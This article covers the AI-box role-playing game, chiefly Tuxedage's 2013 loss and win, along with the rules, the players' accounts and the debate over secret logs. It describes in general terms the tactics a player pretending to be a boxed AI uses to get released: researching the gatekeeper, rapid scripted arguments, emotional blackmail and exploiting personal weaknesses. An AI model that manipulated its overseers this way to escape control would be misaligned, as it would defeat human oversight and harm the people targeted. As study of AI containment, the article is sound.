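# Tuxedage's reported AI-box wins of 2013

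## The AI-box game and Tuxedage's first loss

The AI-box experiment is a text-only role-playing game for two people. The AI player pretends to be an artificial intelligence that its makers have confined to a computer, where it can only type. The other player, the gatekeeper, decides whether to release it. The AI player wins by persuading the gatekeeper to do so before time runs out; otherwise the gatekeeper wins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, devised the game in 2002, and it later gained a small following on LessWrong, the web forum he founded for discussing rationality and AI. In early September 2013, a pseudonymous player called Tuxedage reported two victories, one in each role, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Wins as the AI were much rarer than wins as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage's came about seven months after a loss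 in the same role, after which Tuxedage had sworn off the game.

The game grew out of an argument that Yudkowsky kept having. Somebody would propose building an advanced AI inside sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, and keeping it there until they were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky would answer that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than any human, would persuade its keepers to let it out, because the keepers are part of the security system and humans are not secure. The other person nearly always replied that no words could make them do it, because they could always just say no.

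Nobody had a transhuman AI to test, so Yudkowsky played the part of one himself. If a person believes that even a superhuman mind could not persuade him by text, and an ordinary human then does so in one evening, his belief has failed against a far weaker opponent than the one he had in mind. A win for the gatekeeper is weaker evidence, since a much smarter mind might succeed where one human failed. Yudkowsky acknowledged this asymmetry. He wrote that the players are "not attempting to play a fair game" but trying to resolve a disputed question, and that if one of them has no chance of winning, that is itself an answer. He also thought the gatekeepers' certainty was misplaced from the start, because a person's failure to think of an argument that would convince him does not show that none exists.

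### The standard rules

Yudkowsky wrote the rules down only after he had played two games. Those games required only a promise of secrecy and a two-hour minimum, though he says he followed his later restrictions on the AI player in both. He wished he had thought of the restrictions on the gatekeeper earlier.

The AI player may lie, flatter and manipulate without the usual ethical limits on persuasion, but only within the story. The fictional AI can promise the gatekeeper anything, but the person playing it cannot promise $100 after the game, get a friend to promise it, or hire thugs. The same rule covers threats. Datawitch, summarising the rules after a much later game in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, wrote that the AI may threaten the gatekeeper within the fiction but not with real physical harm. The only real money Yudkowsky allowed was a "handicap", a sum fixed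 beforehand that the AI player pays if the gatekeeper does not give in.

The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count. Neither does a blunder inside the story, such as accepting the AI's blueprint for a nanoscale factory or giving it a supposedly input-only internet connection. In this respect the AI player has a harder job than a real confined AI, which could use such a blunder to escape.

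The gatekeeper can resist by any means at all, including logic, illogic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. But the gatekeeper does have to keep talking, and may not turn away from the screen and listen to classical music for two hours. Nor can the gatekeeper stall by making demands that no human could meet. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player types that here it is, and within the story the cure is real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player announces that a week has passed. When the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player decides what the inspection turns up. None of this obliges the gatekeeper to care. A gatekeeper who has the cure in hand can still say no, and in any dispute about the rules the gatekeeper has the last word. (Tuxedage later found these duties too light, and wrote a version that makes the gatekeeper read and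 answer what the AI player types.)

Yudkowsky set two hours as the game's minimum length, though people speak of it as a limit. Until the time is up, the AI player can lose only by conceding, so the gatekeeper cannot declare at the outset that the AI's hardware will be destroyed the first time it asks to be freed. After two hours, the gatekeeper may leave with the win, but if the AI player keeps the gatekeeper talking, the game continues and a release still counts. Datawitch could have left with a win after two hours but kept playing and gave in after about four.

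Yudkowsky also limited the game to one mind against another. The fictional gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI, and the authority to do it, so there is no committee to convince. The real gatekeeper may not consult friends during play. Yudkowsky noted that a real AI might well escape by persuading a night janitor with a phone, but that this was not the question in dispute. He listed several committee versions that other people might like to try, and suggested they set aside a lot more time.

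The rules also forbid either player from ever revealing more than who won, unless both agree to. Yudkowsky's reason concerned how outsiders would treat a log, the full written record of a game, and readers were still arguing over that reason when Tuxedage played. The public knows only what the players chose to tell about these games. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether that is better than none.

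### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky has reported playing the AI five times. In the first game, in March 2002, the gatekeeper was Nathan Russell and the handicap was $10. Russell let him out. In the second, in July 2002, the gatekeeper was David McFadzean and the handicap was $20. McFadzean also let him out, although by Yudkowsky's account he had known about the first result, thought it proved nothing, and said he could not imagine anything that even a transhuman AI could say to change his mind.

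Outsiders found this hard to believe. Yudkowsky collected some reactions from the forums of Something Awful, an internet comedy site. One poster pointed out that there was no AI at the other end and $10 was at stake, and that anybody could type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. Another wondered whether the games were fakes. Others guessed that Yudkowsky had threatened to destroy the world once he got out, or had offered a trillion dollars. He answered that a gatekeeper would just keep refusing such offers and threats. He has revealed only two things about his actual method, that it involved no clever special trick and that he did it "the hard way".

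People then began to offer Yudkowsky thousands of dollars, $5,000 in the example he gives, if he could get them to release him. Russell had stood to gain $10 by holding out, but these challengers would lose a painful sum if they gave in. Yudkowsky's stated policy had been to play only people who seriously advocated boxing as a way to contain a transhuman AI and who could not imagine losing to one. The new challengers struck him as merely curious, but the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford the loss, he played three of them, winning the first game and losing the next two.

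He then stopped, saying he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He wrote that he had made a desperate effort and lost anyway, and that it wrecked him for that day and the day after.

The inventor of the game won both of his games for small sums and one of his three for large sums. Five games are too few to show that the size of the stakes affected the results, though the gatekeeper from the one high-stakes win later argued that it did. The stakes rose at the same time as the gatekeepers changed from people convinced that boxing would work to curious people with money. Either change might have made the difference, or neither.

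### The game of January 2013

Tuxedage first played as the AI in a game reported on 21 January 2013 in the LessWrong post *I attempted the AI Box Experiment (and lost)*. The gatekeeper, a player who used the names Leotal and MixedNuts, never released the AI and so won.

The game was evidently long. Tuxedage reports that SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage in September, said afterwards that he did not know how Leotal had withstood "six hours" of it. SoundLogic did not play in the January game, so the figure is second-hand, but even if it is only roughly right, the game ran well past the two-hour minimum. Under the standard rules, a game can last that long only if the players agree on a longer minimum beforehand or the gatekeeper chooses to stay.

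Tuxedage put so much work into the game that one reader called the amount scary. Part of the work was research on the gatekeeper. Another reader objected that a confined AI could not research its guard, because it would have only the information its captors thought safe to give it. The objection is fair for an AI confined that strictly, but the standard rules do not exclude such research, and Tuxedage researched the gatekeeper again before the September win.

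The post also advised future AI players to flatter the gatekeeper and get him to like them, tell him false things about themselves to win his sympathy, and keep personal insults in reserve. One reader found this advice contradictory, since for him the first insult would undo all the flattery. Tuxedage probably meant, as that reader also suggested, that the AI player should choose among these methods to suit the gatekeeper. All of them rely on the gatekeeper's feelings about the person typing, and hardly at all on the merits of releasing an AI. Tuxedage later described most of the tactics in the September win as refined versions of those used in this January loss.

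MixedNuts confirmed the account in a comment under the post. He had treated the experiment as a battle of wits for bragging rights, which he wrote "turned out to be the wrong perspective entirely". Tuxedage had targeted a weakness that MixedNuts knew he had but had not prepared for, because it had never occurred to him that it would matter in a game about releasing an AI. MixedNuts called the experience emotionally wrecking, though probably worse for Tuxedage, and did not expect to play gatekeeper again soon.

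This is an odd statement from a winner, and it is the best evidence that the January game was close. MixedNuts had nothing obvious to gain by flattering an opponent he had just beaten. But he was describing how the game felt, and a gatekeeper can be miserable for hours without coming close to letting the AI out. MixedNuts did not say in that comment that he almost had. The reader who was impressed by the preparation still thought Tuxedage had come close enough that a superhuman intelligence would surely succeed.

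Yudkowsky also commented, proposing a harder version of the game. The gatekeeper can end it at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED" and has told friends beforehand that he will do so at once, so the AI player gets only one sentence, ready to send before the gatekeeper can type. Yudkowsky thought he would still have a decent chance against somebody who really believed in boxing, if the stakes were huge enough to bring him back to the game. Some readers took this as a puzzle about the perfect opening line. Others thought it missed the purpose of the game. One argued that a gatekeeper who refuses to read even the first message has already granted Yudkowsky's point, because he is admitting that he does not trust himself to talk to the AI. Another asked why anyone would build an AI in order not to communicate with it. Their objections show why the standard rules require conversation. The people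 who proposed the box wanted to use the AI inside it, and an AI that nobody listens to is of no use, even if it may be safely confined.

After the January game, Tuxedage declared that they would never play again. In September, they recalled that losing had brought on "incredibly frustrating weird mental states". Yudkowsky had stopped playing for much the same reason, though he had won three games.

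After losing, Tuxedage wrote that winning as the AI was not merely possible but "actually ridiculously easy", and a lot easier than most people assumed. The loss had not led Tuxedage to conclude that the gatekeeper's side of the argument was right. The known results supported a modest claim at most. Even in September, replying to a reader who was exasperated that people kept letting the AI out, Tuxedage could name only two people who had ever won as the AI in a great many games, Yudkowsky and Tuxedage, and then added one more victory in an edit. In January, Tuxedage had played as the AI only once, and lost. By September, Tuxedage had come to think it would be "quite bad" to say winning was easy without a victory to back it up.

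## The two games reported in September 2013

In the September post's first game, Tuxedage was the gatekeeper, and the AI player gave up trying to get out. In the second, Tuxedage played the AI, and SoundLogic released it. Only the second game bears on whether a gatekeeper can be persuaded to release the AI, and most of the post is about that game.

### The win as gatekeeper

The AI player in the first game was Fjoelsvider, a regular in LessWrong's IRC chat room, who believed that an AI could easily escape from a box and wanted to test this. Tuxedage agreed to be the gatekeeper, prepared nothing and had no idea what to expect. They played under the Yudkowsky rules for 1 hour 20 minutes of a possible two hours and typed 7,066 words.

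About halfway through, Tuxedage began to wonder whether a gatekeeper could persuade the AI to stay in the box instead of waiting for time to run out. Tuxedage tried this, and with 40 minutes left Fjoelsvider agreed to stay and so conceded, as the Yudkowsky rules allow.

This game is very weak evidence about boxing. Fjoelsvider thought escape was easy but failed to escape, which may reflect Fjoelsvider's skill as much as the security of the box. Tuxedage does not report what argument changed Fjoelsvider's mind, and we have no statement from Fjoelsvider to compare with Tuxedage's account. A human pretending to be an AI also has no reason to get out except to win the game, so we can learn nothing about a real AI with its own aims from how easily a human player was persuaded to stay in.

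### SoundLogic and the terms of the second game

SoundLogic, also an IRC regular, offered Tuxedage $20 to play and another $40 for a win. Tuxedage had been very reluctant to play the AI again, disliking both the tactics it required and the strain of using them, but says the money was the deciding factor. All the proceeds went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's AI safety research organisation.

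Tuxedage expected readers to suspect that the game was rigged and listed reasons to think otherwise. He and SoundLogic had not known each other before the game, because Tuxedage played only strangers, for fear of ruining friendships. SoundLogic had won every previous game he played as gatekeeper, though Tuxedage does not say how many, and wanted to win this one too. The money went to MIRI, so Tuxedage could not quietly return it to SoundLogic afterwards. The IRC regulars could vouch for how the two had set up the game, and MixedNuts, the gatekeeper from January, read the log and confirmed the result.

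The donation makes a secret refund less likely. It also makes the $40 a weaker penalty, since a LessWrong reader might not much mind giving that money to MIRI. Still, SoundLogic had a financial reason to keep the AI in the box, because the $20 was owed whatever happened, but SoundLogic could avoid paying the $40 by refusing to let the AI out.

### The Tuxedage rules

After two games under the Yudkowsky rules, one in January and one against Fjoelsvider, Tuxedage had decided that the rules left the gatekeeper too many ways to avoid playing. A gatekeeper could type "k" after everything the AI player wrote without reading it, or look at Facebook or chat with other people during the game. Tuxedage altered the rules so that the gatekeeper has to read, consider and answer what the AI player types, and may not do anything else at the same time. Tuxedage thought that the one-letter replies went against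 the spirit of the experiment and that multitasking broke immersion, meaning the degree to which the gatekeeper reacts to the fictional situation as if it were real.

Commenters on Tuxedage's post disagreed about the gatekeeper's duty to reply. One objected that a realistic test should not make things easier for the AI, because nobody designing a real gatekeeping procedure would. Another repeated the argument from January that a boxed AI is no use if its keepers ignore it. A third would have kept the duty to read but let the gatekeeper answer with silence or "I don't want to talk about it". This last proposal seems the best of the three, because the game would still be a conversation but the AI player could no longer dictate its speed.

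The complete rules contain more than these two changes. When a later LessWrong post, *AI Box Experiment: Are people still interested?*, invited people to play under them, one reader noticed that the rules require the gatekeeper, but not the AI player, to stay engaged throughout. The AI player could therefore leave the gatekeeper staring at a blank screen for half an hour, or send him insults and obscenity, until he gave up. Another participant wanted to keep allowing this, as long as gatekeepers were warned beforehand. The first reader also complained that the AI player supplies all the facts of the setting while the fictional AI is free to lie, with nothing to mark which statements are true within the story. A second reader found it strange that one clause lets the AI player reduce the wager after the game, and took it to mean that a winning AI player may accept less money than agreed.

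These complaints about the rules are reasonable, but they do not explain SoundLogic's loss. He let the AI out rather than walking out in boredom or disgust, and by Tuxedage's account he lost the full $40.

A reader asked both players whether the rule changes had decided the game, and neither thought so. SoundLogic called the changes patches for a few holes and doubted that they had made a difference. Tuxedage believed he could have won this game under the Yudkowsky rules too, but thought those rules would make his chances against other gatekeepers very slightly lower. He had designed the new rules to help the AI player a little by removing the worst of the gatekeeper's techniques. SoundLogic was different because he was curious and would have read and answered the messages anyway. Somebody else remarked that people without curiosity were unlikely to play this game, much less pay to play it.

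The post itself gives the rule a somewhat larger role. Tuxedage planned to argue so fast that SoundLogic had no time to think, and writes that the duty to respond helped with this. A curious gatekeeper under the Yudkowsky rules would still have read everything, but he could have gone quiet for five minutes when an argument began to persuade him. So the rule probably helped Tuxedage somewhat, though how much is unknown. SoundLogic could still have used the main defences that Tuxedage recommends to gatekeepers, which are to commit beforehand to refusing, ask questions, give half-hearted answers to anything difficult, be illogical, and drop out of character if necessary.

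### How Tuxedage prepared and played

Tuxedage had spent a long time since the January game thinking about what might have won it. Once the new game was arranged, Tuxedage tried to learn how SoundLogic reasoned and what sort of person he was, including whether he was a utilitarian (someone who judges acts by their total effect on well-being) and of what kind, what he thought about AI, and what might convince him that an AI was friendly. Some of this information came second-hand. When asked later how much of the argument was tailored to SoundLogic, Tuxedage said only "High".

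Tuxedage brainstormed for a few hours over several sittings and produced a script of 30 to 40 possible approaches. Tuxedage describes them only by type: logical arguments, emotional blackmail, pleading, demands, and "basilisks", LessWrong slang for ideas that supposedly harm whoever thinks about them. Tuxedage estimated how long each approach would take and found that there would be time for seven or eight at most, so the choice mattered. The order mattered too, because the approaches were supposed to strengthen one another, with the best kept for last.

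The script was meant to let Tuxedage argue quickly. Tuxedage compared the method to "logical speed chess", in which one argument or contradiction follows another before the gatekeeper can examine either. An AI player cannot keep up that pace while inventing each argument on the spot, and Tuxedage had not seen any other AI player prepare a stock of arguments. The arguments should also be new to the gatekeeper, who will be best at countering the ones he already knows.

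One commenter thought this planning was a good stand-in for a real AI's superior intelligence. The comparison has some merit, because hours of work on a single conversation let an ordinary person answer faster and with more foresight than he could unaided, which is roughly how a much quicker mind would seem to the gatekeeper. But the method depends on the gatekeeper having to respond at once, so we learn less from it about a gatekeeper who can leave the conversation and take a break.

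Tuxedage expected to win the game against SoundLogic but was so nervous that typing became difficult. About halfway through, one approach was working, but Tuxedage failed to press it and improvised something outside the script. This wasted time and broke the immersion built up earlier. SoundLogic said afterwards that he had been close to giving in at that point and that more pressure might have been enough. He gave in later in the game. Tuxedage does not give this game's duration or word count, although the post gives both for the game against Fjoelsvider.

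Tuxedage also had a final tactic that he never used. It depended on making the gatekeeper lose his sense of reality, so it needed a long build-up of immersion. The rules did not forbid it, but Tuxedage found it uncomfortable to think about and classed it as extreme "Dark Arts", the LessWrong name for persuasion that exploits a person's weaknesses. After the game, he spent almost as long as the game itself had taken making sure that SoundLogic was all right and discussing the game with him, including the unused tactic.

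All this seems inconsistent with Tuxedage's claim in January that winning as the AI was "ridiculously easy". In the September post, Tuxedage called the game "impossible", told AI players not to feel bad about losing, and said that a gatekeeper should win by default. Tuxedage also gave a more careful version of the underlying idea, doubting that any easy trigger works on everybody but suggesting that each person might have a difficult one, which the AI player has to find. If that is right, the win against SoundLogic is mainly evidence about SoundLogic, and about what somebody can do with several hours to study one person.

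### What SoundLogic said

Before the game, SoundLogic said he could not imagine what class of arguments might move him. He took this as a gap in his knowledge rather than a sign that he was safe, and he was curious how he would react. A commenter under Tuxedage's post later wrote that no attack seemed likely to work and that perhaps the thing to do was pay somebody to try. SoundLogic replied that he had been unable to imagine a working argument either, but the evidence indicated that such arguments existed, so he had paid to find out and thought it had been worth it.

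This made SoundLogic different from the opponents Yudkowsky first looked for, who were convinced that boxing would work. He already suspected that he might be wrong about himself, so Tuxedage did not have to overcome the certainty that the game was invented to test.

He found Tuxedage "far more clever and manipulative than I expected" and thought the manipulation alone was worth his $40. He believed the mistake halfway through had hurt Tuxedage's chances, though not enough to change the result. He had expected some of the techniques, but others took him completely by surprise. Most of his admiration came after the game, when he was "less 'inside'" it and could look at the plan as a whole. He called the list of things Tuxedage still had in reserve really terrifying. He also thought he would now know much better how to handle such a situation.

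He was more guarded about the unused tactic. He told Tuxedage that it would have beaten him if done right, and that he would probably have forgiven Tuxedage in the end but would have been seriously upset for a long time. He advised using it with great care.

The remark suggests that the further tactic would have put pressure on SoundLogic himself and not only on his character. This is hard to judge from outside, because he had just lost and may well have overestimated what the tactic would have done to him, particularly as the person who beat him was describing it. One reader was surprised that any threat inside a fiction could work, since the player knows it is empty. One of the two players replied that this reasoning was mostly sound but had a few exceptions, which "may or may not have happened in our game".

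### The estimates before and after

Tuxedage asked SoundLogic for a set of probabilities before the game and again after it. Two of the terms need explaining. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do intellectual work of all kinds about as well as people can. An Oracle AI only answers questions and has no other way to act on the world. The answers, as Tuxedage reports them, were these:

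| Question put to SoundLogic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone create AGI this century? | 40% | 60% |
| Would an Oracle AI beat SoundLogic in a similar game? | 30% | 99–100% |
| Would an Oracle AI beat an average person? | 70% | 99–100% |
| Will Tuxedage beat SoundLogic? | 1%, raised to 10% | (Tuxedage won) |
| Would Tuxedage beat an average person? | (not asked) | 90% |

SoundLogic based his forecast of 1% on what he knew about Tuxedage personally. Before playing, he raised it to 10% after hearing stories about Tuxedage's earlier games. A single win does not show that the 10% forecast was bad, since events with a one-in-ten chance happen often.

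SoundLogic's leap from 30% to near certainty would make sense, even if the loss hadn't badly shaken him, if he assumed that an Oracle AI could do anything Tuxedage could do. Losing to Tuxedage would then raise his estimate of the AI's chance to almost 100%, whatever it had been before. The same assumption gives the estimate he should have reached if he had won. His original 30% has to be an average over the two possible results: a 10% chance that Tuxedage wins, in which case the AI's chance is about 100%, and a 90% chance that Tuxedage loses. The AI's chance in the second case must therefore be about 22%, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.22 is roughly 0.3. Winning should thus have made him slightly more confident in himself. This arithmetic does not explain why the two gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage later that month also raised their estimates. A narrow escape may have alarmed them, or the game may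 impress people whoever wins.

SoundLogic had thought himself much harder to persuade than an average person, so after losing he naturally concluded that an average person would do no better. That conclusion may be wrong. One commenter suspected that LessWrong players let the AI out because they take arguments too seriously, a weakness most people lack. SoundLogic's 90% estimate for Tuxedage against an average person has even less support. When he gave it, Tuxedage had only two reported games as the AI, one loss and one win, and neither opponent was an average person.

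SoundLogic's reason for changing his AGI estimate by twenty percentage points was indirect. He said Tuxedage had taught him more about how humans work, which gave him a better idea of how Yudkowsky thinks and made him think Yudkowsky was more likely to succeed. The game contained no information about progress in AI. Such a large change after an evening's role-play is a reason to treat the other answers more as impressions than as measurements.

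The numbers are decent evidence that the game changed SoundLogic's mind, but weak evidence that his new opinions were correct. He had seen the arguments and felt their effect, which nobody outside the game had. But he gave the numbers to Tuxedage, who had just beaten him in a game he had paid to play. After the later games, Tuxedage wondered whether gatekeepers were impressed partly because they wanted to feel their money was well spent, and the same doubt applies here.

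### SoundLogic's second thoughts

In the comments, a reader asked whether SoundLogic endorsed his decision to let the AI out. At first he replied that he was not completely sure. He said he could not say much more without breaking the secrecy rule, and that he would be more interested in how he felt in a week or so.

When someone later asked whether he stood by the decision or had simply had a lapse of judgement, he replied under Tuxedage's post, "After a fair bit of thought, I don't." He would not call the lapse purely spur of the moment, because it had lasted quite a while. He suggested that Tuxedage had induced a "let the AI out of the box phase".

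So Tuxedage did not give SoundLogic a reason for releasing the AI that he still accepted after thinking it over. This hardly matters for Yudkowsky's claim, since a real keeper who opened the box during such a phase could not undo the release by changing his mind a week later. It matters more for anybody designing a box, because if the effect wears off, a compulsory delay between the decision and the release might have stopped this AI. A cleverer AI might produce a phase that outlasts the delay. Nobody seems to have asked SoundLogic for a new set of probabilities after he changed his mind.

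## The unpublished logs and the readers' response

Neither SoundLogic nor Tuxedage published the log, so readers could not judge what had led SoundLogic to release the AI, a decision he no longer stood by. They had to rely on what the two players chose to disclose and on the word of MixedNuts, the gatekeeper who had beaten Tuxedage in January.

### The check by MixedNuts

Tuxedage let MixedNuts read the log and reports that MixedNuts confirmed the outcome, found no broken rules, and saw no tactic that went against the general spirit of the experiment. Somebody who had read the log, evidently MixedNuts, also confirmed in a one-sentence comment under the post that the game followed the rules.

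This makes it very unlikely that Tuxedage invented the game. To do so, Tuxedage and SoundLogic would have had to fake a convincing log for MixedNuts to read, or MixedNuts would have had to lie as well. But a log contains only what the players typed, so MixedNuts couldn't use it to determine how much SoundLogic wanted to win. A gatekeeper who gave in out of curiosity or politeness might type much the same things as one who resisted to the end. One reader later wondered whether SoundLogic had let the AI out as a sign of respect for a good opponent, since he had so little to lose. MixedNuts may have formed an opinion about this, but Tuxedage doesn't report one. MixedNuts also couldn't have seen any arrangement the players made outside the log.

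Tuxedage called MixedNuts a "sorta independent authority", which is about right. MixedNuts had played against Tuxedage and won, so he knew Tuxedage's methods and had no obvious reason to do him a favour. But Tuxedage picked him, and MixedNuts had found his own game emotionally wrecking, so he was not the most likely person to suspect that another gatekeeper had given in too easily. The players were also a small group who shared logs privately. By September, MixedNuts had overcome his reluctance and won a second game as gatekeeper, and somebody who had read that log warned future AI players that he was extremely ruthless.

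Some readers wanted a better check on the reported wins. One hoped that Yudkowsky, at least, would read the log, and Tuxedage apparently offered to show it to him in exchange for seeing Yudkowsky's own. Another wanted a group of capable judges to read all the secret logs and vouch for them.

After Yudkowsky's first games, Hal (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, made a proposal on a mailing list that would have dealt with the question MixedNuts could not answer. Hal suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before play and offer him reasons for keeping the AI in. People could then read how firmly he was committed, and would be more impressed if he changed his mind, even without seeing the game. Tuxedage came close to this by publishing some of SoundLogic's answers from before the game, but only Tuxedage had asked the questions, and the answers mainly show that SoundLogic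 was curious.

### Reasons for keeping the logs private

The original reason for keeping the logs private dates from July 2002, when somebody asked to see the conversations from the first two games. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) refused because he didn't want everyone to read the transcript and decide that it would not have convinced them. He thought advocates of boxing would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper. He added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives full control of a computer).

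Tuxedage agreed with him, and a commenter explained that people who can defeat one tactic think they can defeat the tactician, forgetting that he would have tried something else on them. This fits the SoundLogic game, since anyone else reading that log would see arguments chosen for another person.

One reader suggested that publishing a log might also reveal the gatekeeper's personal weaknesses, since the AI player sets ethics aside and attacks the gatekeeper psychologically. Tuxedage confirmed that this was one of the reasons for not publishing. It is the best of them, because it would hold even if publication persuaded every sceptic, but the gatekeeper can waive it. When a reader offered $20 to see the log, someone who was evidently SoundLogic replied that he might consider it for $1,000 and a promise of secrecy, provided that Tuxedage agreed too.

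The AI player may also have reason to want secrecy. A reader of the January post said that if he ever played the AI he would insist on it, because he might have to say "a lot of horrible, horrible things". So the promise of secrecy probably affects how people play as well as what they report afterwards. In September, a commenter asked whether anyone could win as the AI if the log was going to be public, even with the AI player anonymous. A gatekeeper who expects an audience has an extra reason to refuse, because he has to consider his reputation.

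Finally, a published script would be of little use in later games. Tuxedage did not state this reason explicitly, but advised AI players to find arguments completely new to the gatekeeper, and was by then asking a fee for further games. A reader suggested, as a compromise, that Tuxedage publish only the tenth-best argument and everything below it. Tuxedage promised to think carefully about revealing any original arguments, and meanwhile pointed to weaker ones already public on RationalWiki, a couple of blogs and LessWrong itself.

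Tuxedage turned down the $20. When another reader offered an extra $100 for winning a future game and publishing the dialogue, Tuxedage answered that only "truly absurd amounts of money" might be enough and that another game would probably cost less. Later, Tuxedage ruled out releasing the logs at any price. A reader remarked that this sounded like an invitation to a second AI-box experiment, with real stakes, in which people would try to talk Tuxedage into releasing them.

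### The case for publishing

Yudkowsky's reason depends on readers asking only whether a tactic would have worked on them. One commenter objected that this wasn't what he cared about. Even if he was too proud to admit that an argument might persuade him, he could easily admit that it might persuade some other gatekeeper, and each new example would make it look less wise to put a human in charge of the box. He pointed out that people already reason this way when they oppose dictators without thinking that absolute power would corrupt them personally. He also expected the log of some AI victory to come out eventually, and if that game was weaker than Tuxedage's, readers would feel even safer than before.

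The sensible reply to his prediction was that a leak was far from certain, because few people play, fewer win as the AI, and the rules demand secrecy. On his main point, the commenter who wanted examples had the stronger case. Another commenter warned that retelling arguments designed to cause emotional turmoil can hurt people, and that a reader may not recognise some attacks in a transcript. This second commenter's evidence was a story about a teacher of neuro-linguistic programming, a school of persuasion and self-help, who had supposedly left a listener unable to urinate, without the audience noticing how it was done. Others were unimpressed, and one noted that most serious psychologists consider the field discredited.

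He had also asked whether future gatekeepers shouldn't learn some of the strategies in advance. Somebody answered that reading a few logs would not immunise anyone, and recommended years of therapy, many hours of meditation, practice in the AI's role and soldiers' training in resisting torture, but still thought the job would be dangerous. The same disagreement had come up on the forum of Eclipse Phase, a science-fiction role-playing game, where Byzantine Laser, in *The AI Box Experiment*, suggested that a list of winning tactics would be a good start on preventing them. Another user, Arenamontanus, replied that the list would contain only what unaided humans can think of, so it would be like a trap for humans that chimps had tested on chimps. He granted that humans and chimps share some limitations, so the list would help a little. It would presumably help much more against a human player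 like Tuxedage than against an AI that thinks better than its gatekeepers.

A less friendly reader told Tuxedage that the real reason for secrecy was embarrassment at how weak the winning argument looked in retrospect, and thought the same of every other unpublished game. Nobody can refute this without the log. If the reader was right, Tuxedage would be less impressive, but that would be little reassurance about gatekeepers, because a weak-looking argument would still have beaten an experienced one who was trying to win. Another reader thought a log would do less harm than Yudkowsky feared if readers also knew how many approaches Tuxedage had left unused, and that one he did use had gone wrong.

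Some logs were in fact public. Tuxedage, or somebody equally well informed, recalled at least four or five, and said they weren't particularly interesting because the gatekeeper won every time. A sceptic who went looking for evidence in 2013 would therefore have found only AI players failing, which must have made the secret victories harder to believe. (A player called pinkgothic published a log in 2015.)

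One reader, who said he was prompted by Tuxedage learning to win, proposed having strangers play under pseudonyms and making the logs public, to provide both privacy and evidence. This would protect both players' reputations and stop the AI player from researching the gatekeeper, which he thought was against the spirit of the experiment. Somebody objected that a real AI might have talked with its keeper many times before trying to escape. The proposer answered that two players could meet again under the same pseudonyms, and that he wanted to prevent players from digging up a person's identity and reading his Facebook page. Another critic thought the plan would weaken the warning. He thought hearing that even humans playing the AI sometimes get out is more effective than a list of 15 arguments that might persuade a guard, because people will think they can prepare for the list.

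The plan would have answered most of the complaints about secrecy, but it would also have removed much of what Tuxedage relied on. If AI players then stopped winning, the public logs would show that an unprepared stranger usually fails, but not how prepared players had won.

### How readers explained the wins

LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* (2020) lists Tuxedage's post with 168 comments. Some commenters were alarmed. One had a knot in his stomach and shivered at the thought of such a mind acting against him. He could easily see himself losing as a gatekeeper, because his political opinions had changed so much over the previous year and a half that his past and present selves would each consider the other dangerously deluded. Another reader thought it 96% likely that at least one person in ten thousand could win as the AI, and promised MIRI $50 if Tuxedage won again. Tuxedage agreed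 that a significant number of people could occasionally win with enough practice and effort.

Others were baffled. "What in god's name are you people saying to each other in there?" asked one, who considered himself normally empathetic and couldn't see how chat messages in an openly fictional game could upset anybody so much. People replied that some find even email draining, that thoughts of one's own death can be painful, and that a novel had put one of them into a real depression. The reader who mentioned the novel still had trouble imagining how anyone could do this in two hours to a person who was on guard against it. Another reader answered more directly that strong AI players find personal information about the gatekeeper and use it to break him emotionally. This agrees with what Tuxedage and MixedNuts disclosed, though Tuxedage had also prepared logical arguments.

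Some baffled readers became suspicious. One commenter reasoned that neither character has any incentive to keep a promise, so bargaining inside the story should end in an impasse. He concluded that the AI players must be using some kind of real-world blackmail, though not threats of kidnapping. He had in mind a claim that superintelligent AI really is coming soon, and that the gatekeeper's children will suffer for it unless he commits to releasing every AI, including the fictional one. He acknowledged that this argument would work only on somebody who already half believed it. People had suspected Yudkowsky of cruder cheating. In *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a LessWrong discussion, JGWeissman quoted Yudkowsky's assurance that he hadn't bribed the other player. MixedNuts's reading of the log is some evidence against bribery in Tuxedage's case too, but his judgement that a tactic was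 within the spirit of the game might not satisfy the commenter who suspected blackmail.

The collusion theory is simpler. Its supporters imagine the AI player asking whether the gatekeeper agrees that AI is scary, pointing out that an AI win would make more people take the danger seriously, and then asking him to pretend to lose. One reader thought this was a clever idea when there had been only one experiment, but that it now required a whole conspiracy of liars. Someone replied that it didn't, because Yudkowsky could have cheated and SoundLogic could just be an incompetent gatekeeper.

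A gatekeeper who had himself released Yudkowsky gave a better reply in another discussion. He asked why Yudkowsky, if he had won by collusion, went on to play two more games for large sums and lost them. Someone who knew his wins were fake would hardly have expected to beat people with real money at risk. The gatekeeper still favoured boxing where it made sense, and he didn't think the games showed that Yudkowsky was inhumanly persuasive or that boxing would fail. His argument doesn't cover SoundLogic, whom he had no part in testing. A similar argument does apply to Tuxedage, who could have staged a victory in January if willing to do so, but instead reported the loss in full.

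SoundLogic's earlier wins as gatekeeper are some evidence that he wasn't incompetent, though Tuxedage doesn't say how good his opponents were in those games.

Another group of readers blamed LessWrong, whose members like to decide by expected utility, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. One commenter pointed out that the full sums for keeping the AI in and for letting it out are both endless. The AI player can pick the frightening terms from one and the attractive terms from the other, and a typical LessWrong reader will add them up and open the box. The commenter said a reasonable person would ignore the argument, since nobody had taught him to calculate badly. Someone replied that reasonable people have weaknesses of their own, and might be swayed by the argument that it is unchristian or illiberal to imprison a being that has done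 nothing wrong.

### Earlier wins by other players

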